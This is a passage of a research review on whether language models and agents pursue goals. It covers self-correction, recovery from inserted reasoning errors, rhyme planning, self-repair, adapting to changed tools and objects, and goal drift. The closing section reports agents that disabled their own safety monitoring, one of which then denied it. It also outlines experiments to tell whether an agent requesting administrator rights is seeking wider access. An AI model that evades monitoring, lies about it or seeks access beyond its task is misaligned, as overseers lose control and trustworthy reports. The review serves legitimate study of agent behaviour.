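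To look for an internal cause, McKenzie and colleagues paired 38 unsteered answers with their own questions, then shuffled them so that each answer followed the wrong question. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the two sets. Since both sets contain the same questions and answers, these features respond to whether a question and an answer belong together, unless the differences arose by chance. A model needs that kind of information to notice that it has left the task.

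Disabling the 26 features cut the share of responses with more than one attempt from 7.4% to 5.5%, so most restarts still occurred without them. Disabling random features of similar activity did not reduce successful self-correction, and disabling the 26 features also had an effect on 20 new questions. Roughly half of the 26 were more active when the answer was off topic and the others when it was on topic, and McKenzie and colleagues don't claim to have found a distinct monitoring mechanism.

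Telling the model to stop and get back on track when it noticed a digression raised the multi-attempt rate to 31.7%. About half of the restarts led to a better answer, much as before, so the model tried again more often but was no better at correcting itself. The instruction may have directed the model's attention to the question, or it may only have made phrases like "wait" more likely. The second explanation would be more plausible if the same instruction also caused restarts in good, unsteered answers.

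Training had a similar effect on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained it on artificial responses that began off topic, acknowledged the error and then answered correctly. They trained it only on the correction, so that it would not learn to digress. As the share of these examples rose, the model restarted more often under steering, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. It had apparently learned to attempt corrections more often without getting better at them. The researchers tried only one training method and did not steer the model during training, so other methods might work better.

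### Errors inserted into written reasoning

Steering keeps pushing the model during any recovery, whereas an error inserted into its written reasoning disturbs it only once. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted such errors into the reasoning of an early model that wrote a few sentences before choosing an answer. They replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed.

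In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owners had at least four, so the right answer was 7.2%. When the inserted sentence misstated the 24% as 20%, the model correctly calculated 6% from the wrong number. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer. The model continued the mistaken reasoning even though the question still contained the correct figure.

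Inserted mistakes changed roughly half of the answers on the algebra problems, averaged over the positions of the mistakes, and about 7% on easy science questions. The lower figure is weak evidence of recovery, because the model got 96% of the science questions right without any written reasoning and may have ignored the reasoning that contained the mistake. A test of recovery requires problems on which the model needs the reasoning that the experimenter disturbs.

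Later models reason at much greater length and often write that they are checking or reconsidering a step. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested whether this helps models recover when their reasoning goes off track. They began a model's reasoning with a passage that rambled without saying anything useful, solved an unrelated problem, solved a slightly altered version of the question, or reached a wrong answer. The model then continued as if it had written the passage itself.

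A language model can fail to return to its task even when it is able to recognize that a passage is unhelpful. When asked directly, the larger models identified unrelated passages as unhelpful almost perfectly, but they rarely recovered when the same kind of passage was already in their reasoning. In the most extreme case, accuracy fell by 92%. With short unrelated passages, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

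Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the largest model failed after a short unrelated passage was inserted. In 28, it carried on with the inserted line of thought. In 29, it stopped to reconsider at least once, but it checked its work on the inserted problem without noticing that it was the wrong one. Its self-correction followed the recent text instead of the task. An instruction to look for mistakes made almost no difference. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped when the inserted text was a wrong solution, but accuracy in those cases still reached at most about half its normal level.

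A newer study, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), found much better recovery. It let nine models begin their own correct reasoning, then disturbed it at one of five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. The seven kinds of disturbance included random characters, an encyclopedia paragraph, a false mathematical fact and the start of an unrelated train of thought. The models usually still got the right answer. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps, with room to reason between them.

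The two studies share several models, so a difference in models probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Yang and colleagues replaced the start of the reasoning, so the model had only the question to guide it back. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, the disturbance came after the model had done some correct work, and the model could recover partly by continuing that work. Early disturbances did more damage, which fits this explanation. Von Recum and colleagues also used only problems that all the models had solved, which makes recovery easier.

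In an experiment by von Recum and colleagues, recovery depended much more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had started it. When QwQ-32B, a strong model, took over disturbed reasoning from the weakest model, it usually reached the right answer on 97.1% of problems. The weakest model did so on 65.3% of problems when it continued its own reasoning and 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's.

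Expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. In undisturbed reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, and the share rose sharply after most disturbances. When the researchers paraphrased the earlier reasoning without changing its meaning, the models continued in the paraphrase's more confident style. Doubt fell to about 8% of the sentences that followed, and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change. Adding "Wait" after an unrelated passage near the beginning raised recovery on logic problems by 20.5 percentage points, although the word contains no information about the task.

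### Planned rhymes

A rhyming couplet gives a model an outcome to reach several words ahead. The model could choose the rhyme only when it gets to the end of the line, or choose it earlier and write toward it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes the best-known test, which Lindsey and colleagues ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model normally ended the second with "rabbit".

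Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the words leading to the ending to suit "habit". When they injected a different word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. It usually wrote a sensible new line leading to the injected word, such as one about a meadow that ended in "green".

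By the standard of reading an outcome, editing it and checking for a workable new route, this is strong evidence that the planned word influences how the model writes the line, but weaker evidence that the task influences the plan. The line about the meadow followed one ending in "light", so ending it with the injected word "green" broke the rhyme. A system that checked its plan against the task should have rejected "green". Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

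Other models often rhyme without such a plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, especially in larger models. When they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's new lines took the other rhyme, but the replacement had almost no effect in the other models. In those models, changing the activations at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme. They apparently use that word directly when they produce the rhyme, rather than a plan stored at the line break.

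Jacopin tested four smaller models and found no plan at the line break either. Injecting a word there usually made that word the first of the new line and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin treats this as a limit on where the original result applies, not a refutation, because the tests used much smaller models and a different method to find features.

Changing a model's rhyme by steering it is also not enough to show that the model writes toward its ending. *What's the plan?* (2026) proposes removing the first line and asking the model to supply the last word again. If the rest of the second line leads up to the planned rhyme, the model should often choose a word with that rhyme anyway. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used a related test on Qwen-3 models. In the larger models, steering changed both the rhyme and the words before it. But when the researchers kept those words and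 stopped steering, the models went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the new words had done little to prepare for the new ending.

### Compensation without a goal

Language models also compensate for internal damage, which can look like resistance to being pushed off course. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a model factual sentences to complete, such as one about the sport a baseball player plays. They disabled one attention layer, a part of the network that moves information between words, by replacing its output with what it had produced for other sentences. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred next word had lost.

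Within the calculation of a single word, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, so there is no feedback loop. Cancelling 70% of a disturbance therefore doesn't imply a feedback gain of about 2.3, as it would for a heater with a thermostat. Part of the compensation came from layers that normally reduce the score of the leading word. When the disabled layer contributed less, they had less to reduce. If a later layer always subtracts 40% of what an earlier one adds, losing a contribution of 10 lowers the total by only 6, without any comparison to a target.

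Even simple rescaling can compensate for damage. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disabled smaller components, called attention heads, in several models. They estimate that perhaps 30% of the compensation came from normalisation, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose the activations have a strength of 8 in the direction of the right word and 6 in an unrelated direction. Their overall size is 10, so normalisation gives the right word a strength of 0.8. If disabling a head reduces the word's strength from 8 to 6, the overall size falls to about 8.5. The word's normalised strength is then 0.71, compared with 0.6 if the activations were still divided by 10, so rescaling cancels more than half of the loss.

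The compensation that Rushing and Nanda measured also varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes it overshot, leaving the model with a better prediction than before the damage. McGrath and colleagues could find no obvious benefit from compensation in normal use, because nobody disables the model's layers then, and training had not included randomly disabling components either. They speculate that training may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can compensate.

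Other components may also have compensated for the loss of the 26 features in Llama-3.3-70B, an effect called self-repair. If so, the features matter more in the intact model than the modest drop in restarts suggests.

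## Do language-model agents adjust when their surroundings change?

Language-model agents often adjust when their surroundings change, but they may need many extra actions to do it, and they sometimes keep acting as if nothing had changed. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by clicking on a screen or placing orders. The model only writes text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the action the text describes and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then chooses its next action. Because the model acts and receives results through the harness, any experiment on an agent tests the two together.

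Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, go further and call the model open-loop. At each step, it receives only what the harness puts into its context, so it can't correct an error that the harness leaves out. On one programming benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks with one harness and 55.4% with another, whereas six leading models that shared the first harness were within 4.9 points of each other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery from errors is a property of the harness and doesn't improve when the model does. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the model still has to use the observations it receives, and models with the same harness can respond very differently to the same change.

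### Four causes of a failure to adjust

Suppose a language model drives the robot on the track, and the experimenter moves the charger from cell 10 to cell 4 during the run. If the robot still goes to cell 10, there are at least four possible causes.

| Cause | What might have happened on the track | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not observe the change | The harness reported the charger's position only at the start | Look for the new position in the context, and add it if it is missing |
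| The agent observed the change but did not believe it | The context contains the new position, but the model still treats the charger as being at cell 10 | Ask the model where the charger is, then state the position plainly |
| The agent lacked the ability | The model knows the position but can't work out how to turn round | Set turning round as a task of its own |
| The goal did not govern the action | The model copies its earlier replies, which all said "right" | Rule out the other causes |

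Only the last cause counts against goal pursuit. The experimenter identifies it by ruling out the others, so the diagnosis is only as reliable as the checks on those other causes.

### Seeing a change without believing it

In one run of ALFWorld, a text-based household game, an agent received a description of a table with a knife on it, then wrote that it still needed to find a knife and went to search for one. Wang, Leong and colleagues examined 100 cases of this kind in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (April 2026). Some of the agents had learned from demonstrations and others by reinforcement learning.

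The researchers added a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact to the context and compared the scores, ℓ, that the model gave to the two answers. For a history h and a question q, the measure of belief is

β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)].

The second bracket uses an empty history, ∅, to remove any general tendency to answer that question yes or no. Before the agent's latest action, the models leaned neither way. After the action, but before its result arrived, they leaned strongly toward the wrong answer. The result then moved them only slightly, and on average they still favoured the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

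Adding a plain description of the true situation to the context corrected the models' beliefs and markedly raised their success rate in these cases. Many of the agents were therefore able to finish the task, and acted on the goal once they had the right belief. But the description may have contained more than the overlooked observation, and it also gave the agent the key fact a second time. Repeating the original observation word for word would test whether a reminder is enough. The 100 cases came from runs in which the agent had ignored an observation, so they don't measure how often agents update their beliefs correctly.

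Wang and colleagues then had agents write down what they expected from their last action, compare this with the observation, and revise a written summary of the situation. On unfamiliar household tasks, success rose from 70.8% to 79.1% for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model trained with reinforcement learning, and from 47.6% to 49.8% for the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. According to the paper's formulas, the model already has the new observation when it writes its expectation, so the gain may come from making the comparison explicit, without any real prediction.

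### Renamed tools and moved objects

Experimenters can study adjustment more precisely if they control which facts change. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, August 2026) gave agents 28 tools with meaningless names, so they had to find out by trial what each tool did. Each episode had five tasks, and between tasks seven of the names moved to different tools. Toh and colleagues counted how often agents called a name that had moved, and treated these stale calls as a sign of belief inertia.

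| Model | Stale calls per task | Episodes completed, names fixed | Episodes completed, names moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 55% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 60% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 10% | 0% |

Stale calls are a poor guide to whether an agent adjusts. Claude Sonnet 5 made more than twice as many per task as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it completed all 20 of its episodes. GPT-5.4 made few, but in every episode that it failed, it gave up before it ran out of steps. (The reported totals imply that the averages leave out many of the tasks, so their exact size means little.)

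Trying an old name once is also reasonable, because three quarters of the names stay where they are. A task needs four tools, and on average one of them will have moved since the previous task, so even an agent that adjusts immediately will make some stale calls.

The most efficient way to find a moved tool is to use the tools' old names as a guide. Suppose P used to read a file, Q used to test a connection and R used to list a folder. After the change, P lists, Q reads and R tests. An agent that wants to read a file calls P and gets a list. The listing tool used to be called R, so the agent tries R next and gets a connection test. The testing tool used to be called Q, so the agent calls Q, which reads the file. With seven names in the loop, this method takes at most six extra calls, whereas trying the other names at random takes about 14 on average.

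Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 did not consistently use this method. When names moved, their successful episodes took an average of 152 and 194 actions, compared with 81 and 116 when names stayed fixed. This may be partly because their maps had gaps. By the end of the first task, both models had obtained a working response from only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools. Toh and colleagues also found that more reasoning led to more exhaustive searching, not to the more efficient method. These agents were slow to give up an outdated method but still pursued the outcome, so a few repeated errors are weak evidence of momentum.

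Moving an object is a closer equivalent of moving the charger. In *MAP* (May 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues moved the object required for an ALFWorld task at a random step. They compared a small model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with two versions trained further, one on about 2,000 expert solutions and the other on about 2,000 runs in which an agent first explored and then acted.

| Further training | Success, object stays | Success, object moves | Searched again | Extra steps |
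|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 45.6% | 62.8% | 11.2 |
| Expert solutions | 78.2% | 64.8% | 69.0% | 13.0 |
| Exploring, then acting | 87.1% | 79.5% | 80.9% | 7.3 |

The three versions kept 78%, 83% and 91% of their earlier success. A replayed sequence would usually fail if the object moved before the agent picked it up, so the agents were probably using their observations. The version that had learned to explore first kept the most. This is consistent with compounding error, since expert solutions contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

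But the test was easier when the object moved before the agent had seen it, as sometimes happened, because the move didn't contradict anything the agent believed. A harder test would always move the object after the agent has seen it but before the agent picks it up. Searching again might also be a habit that a missing object triggers. To find out, the experimenter could finish the task for the agent while the object is missing and see whether the agent keeps searching.

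### Going back or going on

After a disturbance, an agent can either restore the earlier state or reach the outcome from where it is now. In October 2026, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, measured the first of these in agents that operate a computer with a mouse and keyboard. The experiment went as follows:

1. Let the agent complete a task, and keep the run only if replaying the recorded actions succeeds every time.
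2. Return the computer to an intermediate point in that run, then take wrong actions from there until the task is off course.
3. Give the agent up to 1, 3 or 10 steps. In one condition it simply continues with the task. In the other, a separate instruction tells it to restore the earlier state and shows it an image of that state.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts if the screen matched the earlier state and the replay completes the task.

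Agents that simply continued rarely restored the earlier state, and EvoCUA-32B did so in under 1% of cases on average. The explicit instruction raised the average recovery rate by 17.86 percentage points. The gains were largest for general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and much smaller for open models with extra training on computer tasks. Bang and colleagues suggest that this training may weaken recovery because its examples show only forward progress.

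Their measure is stricter than goal pursuit, because an agent can reach its goal and still fail. Suppose the experimenter pushes the charger-seeker back from cell 5 to cell 2, and the rest of the original run is five steps right. If the charger-seeker gets ten steps before the replay, it walks to the charger at cell 10 and stops. The replay then moves it on to cell 15, so it fails. If it gets only three steps, it happens to be on cell 5 when time runs out, and the replay takes it to the charger, so it passes.

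EvoCUA-32B almost never restored an earlier state, but it completed 54.9% of the tasks in a standard Linux benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, which gained much more from the instruction to restore, completed 38.8%. When a recovery procedure was added to ordinary runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA-32B's fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are about as large as the variation between runs, and there were only two runs of each kind, so they could be due to chance.

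The gap between the two conditions shows that some agents had an ability they rarely used unless told to, but not that the original goal failed to govern their actions, because the instruction gave them a new goal and a picture of what to aim for. Imperfect restoration also led to false beliefs. In one case, an agent tried to scroll through a font menu as if it were still open, although a terminal window covered the screen.

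### Having an ability and using it

To find out whether a goal governs an agent's actions, an experimenter needs to know how well the agent would do if it used all its relevant abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, estimate this by testing the agent on parts of a task separately. Let R be the agent's average result on the whole task, R₀ the result of random choices, and R_c the result that a simulation predicts from the agent's performance on the parts. Their score is

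GD = (R − R₀)/(R_c − R₀).

Suppose an agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm, the agent's measured abilities predict 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16 cm, the score is 0.5. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 by using them fully. The maximum entropy measure differs mainly in this respect, because it gives a low score to any system that often chooses badly, whatever the reason.

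In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, the agent could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the error. They first asked the agent only to estimate one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

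The experiment covered eight models and ran in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and most then built worse towers than their abilities predicted. Gemini 1.5 Pro took one reading of each of five blocks, wrote that it should probably take several, and went ahead without doing so. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, although no block was taller than that. Its output had identified both the problem and the remedy, so this is fairly good evidence that the goal of building the best towers did not fully govern its actions. It may have had a competing goal of keeping its answers short, which developers may also train models to do.

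Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, even in a task where the software replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text. Neither completed that task perfectly, but both did about as well as their performance on its parts predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when tested on that step alone, but it did no better than the others at the larger task, so it scored lower on how fully it used its abilities.

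The method assumes that agents try hard on the short tasks and that combining the parts needs no further ability. Everitt and colleagues checked the written records and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach. They also found that longer contexts did not explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of the prediction based on its abilities.

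Persistence is harder to interpret. Everitt and colleagues tested whether an agent would rebuild a tower that collapsed partway through or give up. They also counted how many readings an agent took when it could stop at any time. They acknowledge that a language model can get stuck repeating its own output, so a high count could reflect either deliberate effort or habit.

### Goals that drift

An agent that has bought low-emission stocks for 20 quarters can keep acting in line with the goal of reducing emissions just by copying its earlier purchases. So a test needs a case where pursuing the goal and copying those purchases would lead to different actions.

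Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. They gave an agent the overall goal of minimising emissions but told it to maximise profits until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to return to the original goal and sell its high-emission stocks. The published version, *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, reports that the researchers reran any first phase that ended with less than 95% of the portfolio in stocks suited to profit, so every agent started the second phase with a portfolio it needed to change.

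One score measures how much smaller a share of its budget the agent spends on suitable stocks after the temporary goal than in a run without that goal. If the share is 80% in the run without the goal and 60% after it, the drift is 0.2. A separate score measures the failure to sell unsuitable stocks.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases did not drift in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also drifted. Agents more often failed to sell the old stocks than bought the wrong new ones, as one would expect if earlier choices tended to persist.

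Drift grew with the length of the first phase, so Arike and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was that the original instruction loses influence as it gets further away in the context. They replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared. The second was that the agents imitate the growing number of examples in the context. They kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these replies the context contained, the more the agents drifted.

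Copying random strings advances neither the profit goal nor the emissions goal, so it is momentum. The result suggests that imitation grows with context length because longer contexts usually contain more examples to imitate, not because of length itself. But most of the correlations between this test and the original drift were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

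Some of the original drift may also have occurred because agents did not notice that the profit phase was over, which they could find out only by checking the size of the fund with a tool. When the researchers asked agents to state their goal at the end of runs that also included messages in favour of profit, GPT-4o mini usually named one that matched the temporary goal. It may have lost track of the original goal, or its answer may have been another continuation of the text.

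Arike and colleagues advise against using their tests to compare newer models, since the tests were already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up from March 2026, found that recent models generally resist drift better in the original setting but remain susceptible when their context contains a run that has already drifted. In a further test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps and then received the opposite goal for 10, so copying its own earlier trades would guarantee failure. Success varied considerably between model families, and a more explicit instruction helped only some of them.

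### Persistence in a task or pursuit of something further

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring during tasks, and that one of them later denied it.

An agent that is only persisting in its task and one that is pursuing a further outcome can be expected to take the same action whenever that action helps with the task. Suppose an agent repairing a program gets a message denying it access to a file, and it requests administrator rights. It may be responding to the message out of habit, it may need the file to finish the repair, or it may be pursuing wider access for its own sake. The following changes would separate these explanations.

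| What the experimenter changes | Habit triggered by the message | Persistence in the task | Pursuit of wider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Requests rights | Requests rights | Requests rights |
| Shows the agent an easier way to finish without the file | Requests rights | Finishes without them | Requests rights |
| Finishes the repair before the message appears | Requests rights | Stops | Requests rights |
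| Removes the message and offers rights that don't help with the repair | Ignores the offer | Ignores the offer | Accepts the offer |

The experimenter can distinguish persistence in the task from the other two explanations by making the rights useless for the repair, and can distinguish the habit from the pursuit of access by removing the message. The experimenter could also let the repair succeed while the request for rights fails. An agent pursuing access should then look for another way to get it, while one persisting in the repair has no reason to.

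The four causes of a failure to adjust apply here too. An agent that hasn't noticed the repair is finished, or doesn't believe it, will keep requesting rights even if it cares only about the repair. The experimenter should ask it whether the repair is finished before interpreting the request. Wider access might also help with later work, so the agent should know that no further tasks will follow. If the agent never asks for useless rights, that is only weak evidence that it isn't pursuing them, because it may expect a refusal.
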